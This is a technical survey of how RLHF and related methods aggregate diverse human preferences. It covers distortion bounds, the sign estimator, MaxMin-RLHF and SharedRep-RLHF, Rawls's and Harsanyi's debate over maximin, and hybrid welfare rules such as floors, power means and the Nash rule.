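Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) has no connection with the Nash rule beyond the mathematician's name. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average over the raters, against every other policy allowed. Its guarantee follows from an inequality for utilities u and v between 0 and 1:

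σ(k(u − v)) − ½ ≤ k × (u/4 − sv), where s = (σ(k) − ½)/k

The NLHF policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the best average utility, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. The right-hand side must be too, which means that the best average utility is at most 1/(4s) = D(k) times the NLHF policy's average.

RLHF does worst when the comparison data look very different from what the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three responses, a, b and c. Most people love c, get a little from a and nothing from b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, so the rewards for a and b depend on how often each beats c. Both rarely do, but the minority makes b win slightly more often, so b gets a higher reward than a despite a far lower average utility. The response c gets the highest reward, but the starting model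 almost never produces it, and the limit on drift stops training from changing that much. RLHF therefore puts nearly all its probability on b.

If the developer's choices of the two responses in each comparison are correlated, RLHF's distortion can grow without limit even when k is fixed. Gölz and colleagues give the same warning about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes on AI models and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

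### Is RLHF a decent utilitarian aligner?

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the starting model itself. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICML 2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered that RLHF then achieves the best possible distortion up to a constant factor. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

The results differ because of two assumptions. Oko and colleagues analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the rewards can be. They also measure the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model with a number B, which bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the data and the model assign to a response. A twentyfold difference corresponds to a B of 3. In what they call a representative regime, distortion grows roughly in proportion to k × B, so it becomes very large only with the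 kind of extreme mismatch that the exponential result depends on.

How reassuring this is depends on where a developer's comparisons come from. The mismatch stays small when raters compare fresh outputs from the model about to be trained, but it can be large when the developer reuses an old dataset or one built from other companies' models.

In its summary for general readers, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the matched model as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. The technical result is weaker for large k. It shows that RLHF does not do much worse than its data allow, since no method can guarantee a distortion better than proportional to k from single comparisons. But when k is 10, even an optimal method using such data might deliver only a fifth of the achievable average.

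*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion using a different measure, the accuracy of the learned rewards. It shows that for any RLHF algorithm, there is some population for which the learned rewards lie arbitrarily far from the average rewards. A policy based on inaccurate rewards can still serve people well if the rewards rank the right responses highest.

Losses on real preferences may be much smaller than these worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. They trained on one simulated comparison per person, in which each person chose the coffee they had rated higher. For each of six overlapping groups, such as people with children, they compared the result with the best mixture of coffees for that group. The average distortion for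 the worst-served group was 1.28 under NLHF and 1.12 under a mixture that gave every coffee equal probability. NLHF raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups.

Their own method gives people different mixtures depending on which groups they belong to, and it reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08. In theory it achieves the D(k) bound for every group at once, with distortion close to 1 for a group whose members share a favourite. The researchers chose the groups partly by judgement after looking at some of the data, and they required all mixtures to stay fairly close to an even split, which limits how bad the ratios can get. The method also requires information about each user's groups, and it can't help where everyone must use the same policy.

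### Recovering the average

*The Sign Estimator* traces the bias in ordinary pooling to how consistently people choose. Suppose 70% of people score a new response 1 point above the old one, and 30% score it 10 points below. The average difference is −2.3, so the utilitarian rule rejects the new response. But supporters choose it 73% of the time and opponents almost never do, so it gets 51% of the votes and a higher reward than the old one.

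For linear utilities and normally distributed differences between responses, the paper shows that pooling produces a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, where p is their probability of picking one of the two responses. p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. A person's total influence therefore levels off as their preferences get stronger.

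The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, changes one part of the training code. The logistic fit depends on the size of each score gap, while the sign estimator is fitted only to score the response that people chose above the one they rejected. With enough data, it ranks each pair as the majority does. This gives the same ranking as average utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that each deviation from the average preference is as common as its opposite. Because opposite deviations cancel out, people split 50–50 between two responses with the same average utility, and a majority prefers any response with a higher average utility than the other.

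The guarantee doesn't hold without symmetry. In the example of the 70% and the 30%, the majority still chooses the new response, so the sign estimator makes the same mistake as ordinary training. It also fails in the worked example when A's utility for X is 7.5. There, 70% of people share A's mild preference for X, and no equally common opposite preference balances the stronger views of B and C.

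The paper also tested the estimator without assuming symmetry, on simulated personas calibrated to real people. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the population's preferences fell from 12% to 8%. The method needs only anonymous comparisons, so a developer could try it on existing datasets.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* measures the gap by training a real model on simulated preferences. The experiment used Llama-3-8B, a small language model, and a public set of chatbot conversations, with three types of simulated user who preferred long, short or medium-length exchanges. After ordinary training, the reward model agreed with the average user on 89.6% of test pairs. A policy trained directly on the preferences agreed on 67.4%.

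The experiment then replaced the labels with a consensus. For each pair, it repeatedly sampled a choice from all three types until they agreed, and used the shared answer. Agreement rose to 93.9% for the reward model and 71.7% for the policy. This works because of a convenient property of the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that everyone prefers y to y′, given that they agree, are

e^(sum of everyone's score gaps)

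A Bradley–Terry model fitted to consensus labels recovers the sum of utilities, including its intensity. But collecting these labels requires someone from every type to answer the same question, perhaps many times, and people with firm opposing views might never agree.

### Who gains and who loses

An average can hide large differences between people. *Algorithmic Impact*, published in August 2026, examines these differences using a vector that summarises how a model's choices depend on each feature of a response. If people's utilities are weighted sums of those features, each person's welfare is the dot product of their weights and this vector. Finding the utilitarian model is then a linear optimisation problem. The paper measures welfare relative to a model that chooses between two responses at random.

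In this setting, ordinary RLHF gives everyone the same expected welfare as answering each question the way a randomly chosen rater did, provided that training and deployment involve the same mix of questions. In the choice between X and Y, the model would act like X 70% of the time and like Y 30% of the time. If A's utility for X is 7.5, the average is about 6.5, compared with 6.8 from always choosing Y. The equivalence applies to the fitted probabilities, but further optimisation can push the policy closer to always choosing X, which lowers the average towards 6.35.

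A source here is one person's answers to one question. At the RLHF solution, the welfare effects of giving slightly more weight to each source in turn average to zero across the training sources. This is because each source pulls the model towards its own answers, and training stops when the pulls balance. Each source's effect on welfare is a fixed linear function of its pull, so the welfare effects balance too.

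At a utilitarian optimum, extra weight on any single source can't raise welfare, because if it could, a better model would be available. RLHF meets a weaker condition, that the effect of extra weight on welfare is zero on average across sources. It can therefore stop at a point where more weight on one person's answers would raise welfare a lot and more weight on another's would lower it.

The researchers applied the framework to Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences between AI responses, using 2,387 annotators. Ordinary RLHF, random dictatorship and the utilitarian optimum each left some people worse off than random choice would have. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare removed these harms but lowered average welfare, and stricter minimums lowered it further. Mathematically, the minimum acts as extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below it. The calculation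 reduces each response to 15 features, so it can miss benefits and harms that those features don't capture.

### Rater make-up and technical choices

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how much the choice of raters matters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. Raters of the same response disagreed in about 85% of cases.

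The researchers trained seven models of different sizes on various versions of the data and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

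Technical choices often had larger effects:

| Choice | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating, on a five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rating per response | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |
| Keep every rating, reduced to two options | −0.198 |

Keeping every rating may work better partly because it provides more data, since each response had about three raters. More data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging leaves one label per response, as a majority vote does, and still did almost as well. Unlike a majority vote, averaging keeps some information about how strongly people felt.

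The training algorithm mattered even more. When the researchers trained for lower toxicity and higher emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 0.020 on the same ratings.

These results show that apparently technical settings can change a model more than replacing one group of raters with another. They don't show which settings come closest to the utilitarian rule, because Ali and colleagues measured success by how toxic an AI judge found the responses. A model can become less toxic by that measure without giving the 1,095 participants more of what they wanted.

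## Putting the worst-off group first

Under policy X, large gains for group A outweigh a utility of 1 for group C. Maximin rules out that trade, because it ranks policies only by the utility of whoever does worst. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, gives the best-known defence of this priority. (The book first came out in 1971, and 1999 is the date of the revised edition.)

### Rawls's case for maximin

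Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know their class, talents, aims in life or attitude to risk, or how prosperous their society is. He argues they would put equal basic liberties first. They would then add fair equality of opportunity and the "difference principle", which allows social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

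Rawls reaches this principle partly through a rule for making choices under uncertainty: pick the option whose worst outcome is best. In his example, one decision leads to a loss of $700 or a gain of $800 or $1,200, depending on circumstances. Another leads to a loss of $800 or a gain of $700 or $1,400, and a third to a gain of $500, $600 or $800. The rule selects the one that can't pay less than $500. Rawls accepts that this is a poor guide to most choices. He thinks it becomes reasonable when three conditions hold together:

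- The chooser has little or no basis for estimating how likely each outcome is.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

He argues that all three hold to a high degree behind the veil. People there can't calculate their chances of being rich or poor. They would not risk their liberties for extra income, and a principle that maximises utility might permit serious violations of those liberties.

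Rawls also has an argument that doesn't involve risk. Suppose a society has a more fortunate and a less fortunate group, and maximises a weighted average of their prospects. It then values gains to the fortunate for their own sake, although luck has already favoured them and they had no prior claim to more. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974), he separates maximin as a principle of justice from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, and defends the principle without relying on the rule. Showing that the rule is a bad one therefore doesn't refute this argument.

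Rawls, though, compares people by their "primary goods", meaning the rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth that people need whatever else they want. He deliberately ignores how much satisfaction they get from them. He also applies the principle to a society's main institutions and to people's prospects over a whole life, and thinks it a mistake to demand that every transaction be just. A chatbot rating, by contrast, measures satisfaction with one answer. The argument carries over more easily where a model affects people's opportunities, for instance if speakers of a minority language can't get usable medical or legal information from it.

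In the worked example, Rawls's conditions count more strongly against X than against Y. The developer knows the group shares, so probabilities are available. X gives C's members a utility of 1, which may be an outcome they could hardly accept, and that is a reason to reject it. But Y gives them 5. Unless that is also intolerable, the conditions give little reason to choose Z over Y, and a floor rule could exclude X without requiring Z.

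### Leximin

Suppose a fourth policy, V, gives a utility of 8 to A, 7 to B and 6 to C. Its minimum is 6, the same as Z's, so maximin ranks V and Z equally even though V is better for 90% of users and worse for nobody.

Leximin removes this defect. It compares the worst-off group under each policy, and if they tie, it compares the second worst-off, and so on. V and Z tie at 6, but the next-lowest utility is 7 under V and 6 under Z, so leximin picks V. Like maximin, it needs only comparisons of utility levels.

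Rawls called this the lexical difference principle and expected that it would rarely be needed. He thought that when a change would greatly benefit the better-off, there would usually be some way to help the worst-off too. In training, exact ties are rare because utilities are estimates with many decimal places, so developers who want leximin to make a difference have to treat small gaps as ties. This can make rankings inconsistent, because policy A may tie with B, and B with C, while A clearly beats C.

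### Harsanyi's objection

John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports the utilitarian rule, attacked maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), a review of Rawls's book. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so maximin rules out the Chicago job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the job. Harsanyi's basic objection is that maximin lets an outcome determine the whole decision no matter how improbable it is. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, following maximin means acting as if one were almost certain to be the worst-off person in society.

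Harsanyi finds the same fault in the difference principle, which applies maximin to justice. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the doctor would treat the cancer patient, who is worse off, but Harsanyi would treat the otherwise healthy patient, who would benefit more.

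The step from Y to Z has the same structure. Each member of A and B, who make up 90% of users, loses one point, and each member of C, the other 10%, gains one, so average utility falls by 0.8. Maximin requires this step, and would still require it if C were one user in a thousand, or if Z raised C's utility only from 5 to 5.01.

Rawls had considered a version of this objection in his book. He granted that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars to depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. But he answered that such choices don't arise in practice, because equal liberties, open careers and wider education connect people's prospects, so that large gains at the top normally come with gains further down. In 1974 he added that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", a remark Harsanyi quotes. It isn't meant for deciding how a doctor should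 treat patients or how a university should treat its students.

Harsanyi called this reply "singularly inept". A health service faces the doctor's choice with hundreds of thousands of people when it divides its budget between the patients it can help most and the most hopelessly ill, and he asked at what number the principles of morality are supposed to change. He is right that the number of people alone can't settle whether maximin applies. But Rawls also restricts the principle by subject matter, to basic institutions and the goods they distribute. A developer who applies maximin to satisfaction ratings has dropped that restriction. The developer also can't easily rely on Rawls's claim that extreme trade-offs won't occur, because nothing in training links the utilities of different groups in the way Rawls expects a just economy to link incomes.

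The disagreement is narrower than the tone suggests, because Harsanyi thinks utilitarianism and maximin recommend much the same thing in most situations. He also accepts maximin as an approximation in fields such as optimal taxation, because it depends less on detailed comparisons between people.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the principle into a training method for language models. They first prove that a single reward model must misrepresent a distinctive minority.

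A pooled reward model learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. To measure how far two groups disagree, the proof uses the total variation distance. For one choice between two responses, this is simply the difference between how often each group picks the first response. Take a group u that makes up a share η of the data, and choose another group j as a reference point. Then let

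ε = (distance from u to j) − (largest distance from any other group to j)

This is positive when u stands further from j than every other group does. Averaging then leaves the pooled choice probabilities at least ε × (1 − η) away from u's. Because the logistic curve has a limited slope, a gap in probabilities implies a gap in the reward model's parameters, which must differ from u's own by at least

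ε × (1 − η) / (4D)

where D is the maximum length of the feature vector that represents a response. The bound rises as the group becomes more distinctive or its share shrinks.

Suppose A picks X over Y 90% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The pooled rate is 70%, which is 60 percentage points from C's. With A as the reference, ε is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the proof guarantees a gap of at least 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 points. If B also picked X 10% of the time, ε would be zero and the proof would guarantee nothing, although the pooled rate would still be 56 points from B's and C's. The gap the theorem guarantees is therefore often much smaller than the actual gap.

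A further theorem extends the result to the trained policy, which must do worse for group u than a policy tailored to u would. (The proof squares the gap in rewards, but the published formula leaves ε × (1 − η) unsquared, so the guaranteed loss is smaller than stated.) Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for RLHF with one reward model. But maximin also gives everyone the same policy, so switching to it changes who bears the loss without removing it.

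Their method learns a separate reward model for each group. When the groups are unknown, it finds them by expectation-maximisation, alternating between sorting raters into groups and retraining the reward models. The clustering algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues also alternates between these steps, but this method assigns each rater entirely to the reward model that gives the highest combined probability to all of that rater's choices.

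The training objective is to find the policy π that maximises

(lowest of the groups' average rewards under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Chakraborty and colleagues multiply the penalty by β instead of dividing by it, so here a larger β holds the policy closer to the starting model. In each round, the program estimates every group's average reward under the current policy and finds the lowest. It then makes one update that raises that group's reward, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If the policy started out like X, the early updates would all serve group C. Once C caught up with B, the updates would alternate between them, and A's reward would count only if it became the lowest.

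### What the first experiments found

The smaller experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. Simulated majority raters, who supplied 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and minority raters, who supplied the rest, preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive reviews. This was a fairly easy test, because a review can satisfy both groups at once.

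The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. There were three pairs of groups with opposed preferences. In one pair, one group preferred answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could. With equal numbers from these two groups, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At a ratio of ten to one, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance. The clustering algorithm assigned every user to the correct group by its fourth round.

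Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each policy won when GPT-4 judged by each group's taste. In the ten-to-one data, the second group of each pair is the minority.

| Group's taste | One reward model, 10:1 data | One reward model, 1:1 data | MaxMin-RLHF |
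|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary level | 55.1 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| PhD level | 45.1 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| Concise | 54.0 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| Very informative | 46.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| Friendly and funny | 56.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Unfriendly | 45.0 | 52.6 | 55.6 |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the ten-to-one policies by 10 points or more for every minority. But its reward models learned from an even mix of users, so the middle column is a fairer comparison. Its advantage there is 8 points for the PhD-level group and 3 points or less for the others. With 50 prompts judged once each, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The experiment gives good evidence that a lopsided dataset harms the minority under ordinary training, but much weaker evidence that maximin does better when the data are balanced.

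### When the minority's data run short

That left open how MaxMin-RLHF performs on lopsided data, which it was designed to handle. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, AAAI 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with minority shares from 1% to 20%. As the share fell, the minority's score dropped further below that of a policy trained on the true rewards. The minority's score came close to the majority's only when the minority made up about 20% of the data.

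MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward only from that group's comparisons, and the error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a group with a 1% share supplies 100, so its error bound is about ten times what it would be with the whole dataset. Maximin may then direct all the training effort towards a group whose preferences the developer has badly misjudged.

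Mukherjee and colleagues propose to learn what the groups have in common from everybody's data. A frozen language model turns each response into a long list of features, and a shared layer condenses these into K traits, such as brevity or correctness. Each group then has its own set of K weights, which say how much it values each trait:

reward for group u = (weight on trait 1 × trait 1) + … + (weight on trait K × trait K)

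All comparisons train the shared layer, but only group u's comparisons train group u's weights. If the groups have no traits in common, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

According to the paper's error bound, every group's error now shrinks as the whole dataset grows. The method needs less data from a minority because it has less to learn about that group. But the size of the whole dataset can't be all that matters for a very small group, because the method still has to learn the group's weights from its own comparisons, and it can't do so if the group supplies none.

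Two tests compared the methods using small models and simulated preferences. In the film-review test, the majority now preferred short reviews and the minority mainly wanted positive ones. In the other test, which used school-level mathematics problems, the majority mostly valued brevity and the minority mostly valued answers that guide with questions. The table gives the minority's average score, which was 0.81 on the reviews and 0.41 on the mathematics for maximin training on the true rewards.

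| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The shared layer helped at every data share in the review test, most of all at 1%. In the mathematics test it helped up to 10%, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%. One plausible reason is that when a group has enough data of its own, that data captures its tastes better than traits learned mostly from other people. The mathematics scores are also erratic, with MaxMin-RLHF scoring lower with 5% of the data than with 1%. Chance differences between training runs may be larger than the paper's margins of error, which are 0.004 or less for these scores.

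Mukherjee and colleagues cite two other methods that aim to put the worst-off group first. One, from 2024, trains the model without a separate reward model, and the other, from 2025, works while a finished model is generating text.

They also mention a difficulty that affects all of these comparisons between groups. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the choices that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so the data can't determine the constant, but maximin depends on it. In the worked example, adding 2 points to all of C's utilities makes the minimum 3 under X, 7 under Y and 6 under Z, so maximin switches from Z to Y. Mukherjee and colleagues make the levels comparable by assuming a particular mathematical form for rewards, so this interpersonal comparison also rests on an assumption.

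### Why a minimum is sensitive to noise

An average draws on everybody's ratings, while a minimum may rest on those of one small group. Suppose 200 representative users rate policy Y and another 200 rate Z. Group C makes up 10% of users, so it supplies 20 ratings of each. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of the difference between C's two averages is

3 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.95

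C's true utility is one point higher under Z, barely more than one standard error, so the ratings will put Y ahead for C about 15% of the time. With 200 ratings of each policy from C, the standard error would fall to 0.3 and the chance of a wrong ranking to less than 0.1%. The utilitarian rule already has a standard error of 0.3 with the original sample, because it uses all 200 ratings of each policy. The averages it compares differ by 0.8, so it ranks the policies wrongly about 0.4% of the time.

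A representative sample would need 2,000 ratings per policy to include 200 from C. Recruiting extra raters from C is cheaper and doesn't distort maximin, because maximin doesn't depend on group sizes.

Noise also pulls the estimated minimum down, because the lowest of several estimates tends to be one that chance has made too low. This penalises equal policies most. If three groups each have a true utility of 6 and each give 20 ratings, the lowest of their averages will typically be about 5.4. With ten such groups, it will be about 5.0. If a different policy gives one group a utility of 5 and the other nine a utility of 7, its estimated minimum is also about 5.0, because the worst-off group is well below the rest. The equal policy's true advantage of one point therefore disappears in the estimates.

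The worst-off group is even harder to identify when another group is almost as badly off. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate how many comparisons are enough to identify it reliably. That number grows with the inverse fourth power of a measure of the gap between the worst-off group and the next-worst, so halving the gap multiplies the number by about 16. Confusing two nearly level groups may do little immediate harm, but the training loop has to identify the worst-off group in every round, and each mistake directs an update to the wrong group.

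### Splitting and merging groups

Which group is worst-off also depends on how the developer defines groups. Under Z, group A has an average utility of 6. Suppose the developer finds that A consists of two parts, one with 60% of all users and a utility of 6.5 under Z, and the other with 10% of all users and a utility of 3. The average for A is still 6, since (60 × 6.5 + 10 × 3) / 70 = 6. If everyone in A has a utility of 7 under Y, splitting the group lowers Z's minimum from 6 to 3 and leaves Y's at 5. Maximin then switches from Z to Y to protect the smaller part of A, whose members were previously counted as part of the majority.

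Splitting a group can lower a policy's lowest group average but never raise it, because at least one of the new groups must be at or below the old group's average. It follows that merging groups can never lower it. Smaller groups therefore reveal people whose low scores a larger group's average would hide, but each has fewer ratings, which makes the minimum noisier. People with unusual tastes also have a reason to ask to be counted as a separate group, because under maximin a group of any size can determine the result.

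Rawls also had to decide how to define the worst-off group. He considered defining it as everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or as everyone with less than half the median. He conceded that any such definition was bound to be "somewhat ad hoc". He deliberately kept the number of groups small, because giving separate standing to dairy farmers, wheat farmers and every other occupation would create too many competing claims to assess. He could rank the groups he kept by income and wealth, whereas a developer who clusters raters by their preferences has to find both the groups and a scale for ranking them in the same data.

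## Rules between the average and the minimum

Policy Y has neither the highest average utility nor the highest minimum, but it comes fairly close on both. Hybrid rules determine when a compromise like this is best. Most have a setting that moves them towards the utilitarian rule or maximin.

### Formulas and the example

The simplest hybrid is a weighted mixture:

λ × (average utility) + (1 − λ) × (lowest utility)

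The rule is utilitarian when λ is 1 and maximin when λ is 0. In the worked example, X scores 1 + 6.4λ, Y scores 5 + 1.8λ, and Z always scores 6. Z therefore wins when λ is below about 0.56, Y wins between there and about 0.87, and X wins above that.

The floor rule chooses the policy with the highest average utility among those that give every group at least a minimum f. A floor of 4 excludes X, and the rule chooses Y because its average is higher than Z's. Any floor above 1 and up to 5 gives the same result. If the floor is above 5 and up to 6, only Z qualifies. No policy meets a floor above 6, so the developer needs a fallback for that case.

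Power means raise each person's utility to a power p, average the results and undo the power:

(0.7 × a^p + 0.2 × b^p + 0.1 × c^p)^(1/p)

Here a, b and c are the utilities of groups A, B and C. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the weighted geometric mean, which the Nash rule maximises. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum.

| p | X | Y | Z |
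|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 0 (Nash) | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| −1 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| −10 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| −20 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

Y wins for p between about −11.8 and 0.28, X wins above that range and Z below it.

Rank-weighted rules rank people from worst-off to best-off and give more weight to those near the bottom. In one version, the developer imagines drawing k users at random and scores a policy by the expected utility of the worst-off among them. When k is 1, this score is the average utility, and as k grows it approaches the minimum. When k is 2, the worse-off of the two users under X comes from C 19% of the time, from B 32% and from A 49%, so X scores 0.19 × 1 + 0.32 × 5 + 0.49 × 9 = 6.2. Y scores 6.6 and Z scores 6. Y continues to score highest until k reaches 7, when Z overtakes it. Economists call rank-weighted rules generalised Gini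 functions because the score for k = 2 is the average reduced in proportion to the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality.

### Assumptions and defences

The mixture suits someone who thinks that total benefit and the position of the worst-off both matter, and who is willing to state an exchange rate between them. Like rank-weighted rules, it needs comparable levels and differences of utility. An odd weakness is that group C can lose its protection because another group is worse off. Suppose a tiny fourth group, D, has a utility of 0.5 under all three policies. The choice makes no difference to D, but the minimum is now 0.5 under every policy, so the mixture ranks the policies by their averages alone and picks X for any λ above zero.

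A floor is easier to explain to the public because it is a guarantee. A developer could promise, for instance, that speakers of every supported language will get usable medical information. Participants in some veil-of-ignorance experiments have also favoured floors. But the rule treats a utility of 3.9 as intolerable and 4.0 as good enough, and above that line it makes no difference who gains. Rawls considered a principle of average utility with a guaranteed minimum, and objected that its supporters hadn't said how to set the minimum.

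The Nash rule compares proportional changes. Moving from X to Y cuts A's utility by 22%, raises B's by 40% and makes C's five times as high. Weighted by group size, the logarithms of these changes add up to a small gain of 0.05. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed solving bargaining problems by maximising the product of the parties' utilities, each measured from what that party would get if the talks failed. Zero utility therefore has a clear meaning in a negotiation, but there is no obvious equivalent for chatbot users. Some experiments on compromises support the rule.

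Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, point to a more formal defence of power means, which are the only welfare functions that satisfy a set of standard axioms. These include that raising someone's utility counts as an improvement, that everyone's utility counts in the same way, and that multiplying all utilities by the same number doesn't change the ranking. The usual list also requires a rule to ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect, so adding group D doesn't change how a power mean ranks the policies.

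The parameter p also describes a trade-off that people can argue about. Under a power mean, an extra point for someone with utility u counts in proportion to u^(p−1). At p = 0, a point for someone at 1 counts nine times as much as a point for someone at 9. At the threshold of 0.28, it counts about five times as much, so a developer who chooses X over Y by this rule must give C's extra points less priority than that. At the other threshold, −11.8, a point for someone at 5 counts about 73 times as much as one for someone at 7, so choosing Z over Y requires giving extreme priority to the worse-off.

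The rules also differ in how they treat very small groups. Suppose C shrinks from 10% of users to 1%, and A grows to 79%. The Nash rule switches to X, which now scores 7.8 against 7.0 for Y. The rank-weighted rule with k at 2 also switches to X. A floor of 4 and a mixture with λ at 0.7 still select Y because, like maximin, they give the worst-off group special protection whatever its size. This also makes them more exposed to noisy minimums and to the splitting and merging of groups.

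### Training on a hybrid rule

A developer can train on any of these rules by learning a separate reward model for each person or group and then combining the rewards. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyse this approach in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. The reward models share one learned representation, as in SharedRep-RLHF, but here each person has separate weights. When individuals supply too little data, the method learns one reward model per cluster instead. It then merges the rewards using a family of rules that satisfies six axioms from social choice theory.

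Park and colleagues propose another version of their framework to deal with raters who exaggerate. Raters divide 100% among the possible answers instead of choosing one. A system of charges modelled on auctions makes honest reporting each rater's best strategy, under certain assumptions about how raters trade money against influence.

For rules other than the utilitarian one, it matters when the developer combines the groups' utilities. Suppose one response gives two equal-sized groups utilities of 9 and 1, a second gives them 1 and 9, and a bland third response gives both groups 4. If the developer scores each response separately, the Nash rule gives the first two √(9 × 1) = 3 and the bland one 4, so training favours the bland response. But a policy that alternates between the first two gives each group 5 on average. If the developer averages each group's utility over many responses before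 applying the Nash rule, the alternating policy scores higher. The same is true of maximin, while the utilitarian rule prefers the alternating policy under either method.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues describe both scoring each outcome separately and scoring long-run averages. In general, the first fits cases where a single use is what matters, and the second fits policies that run many times. A chatbot answers the same people repeatedly, which is a reason to use averages. But answers that suit other users tomorrow don't help a user who asks one urgent medical question.

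Training on averages is harder because no single response has a fixed score. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) solves this by learning a weight for each objective along with the policy. For the Nash rule, the right weight is the reciprocal of that objective's current average score, so objectives with lower averages count for more.

A simulated agent in a grid of four rooms illustrates the Nash method. The grid had three goals, each representing a different objective, and the training data were 300 random walks. A utilitarian policy headed for the nearest goal and earned a total return of 0.086. The Nash policy visited all three goals and earned 0.082, about 5% less. Jain's fairness index, which equals 1 when all objectives do equally well, was almost 1 for the Nash policy, compared with 0.50 for the utilitarian one. The loss in total return won't always be this small, since it depends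 on how far apart the goals are.

### The projection method

In *Projection Optimization* (2025), Xiong and Singh developed a method for language models that needs less computation and also allows several groups to have different rules. The best policy depends exponentially on the reward, so adding rewards corresponds to multiplying probabilities. A developer who has trained one policy for each objective can therefore blend them into the best policy for any weighted average of the objectives, without further training. This doesn't work for other power means, so the method replaces the original problem with a series of weighted averages.

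Each group states how much it values each objective, which power p it wants to combine them with, and what score c it requires. All the combinations of rewards that meet the requirement make up the group's target set. The practical version of the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Train one policy for each objective, such as harmlessness, helpfulness or humour.
2. Blend these policies using equal weights.
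3. Estimate the blend's average reward on each objective, minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model.
4. Find the nearest point in the target set.
5. Turn the gaps between the current rewards and that point into new weights, and average them with the weights from earlier rounds.
6. Blend the policies again with the averaged weights, and repeat from step 3.

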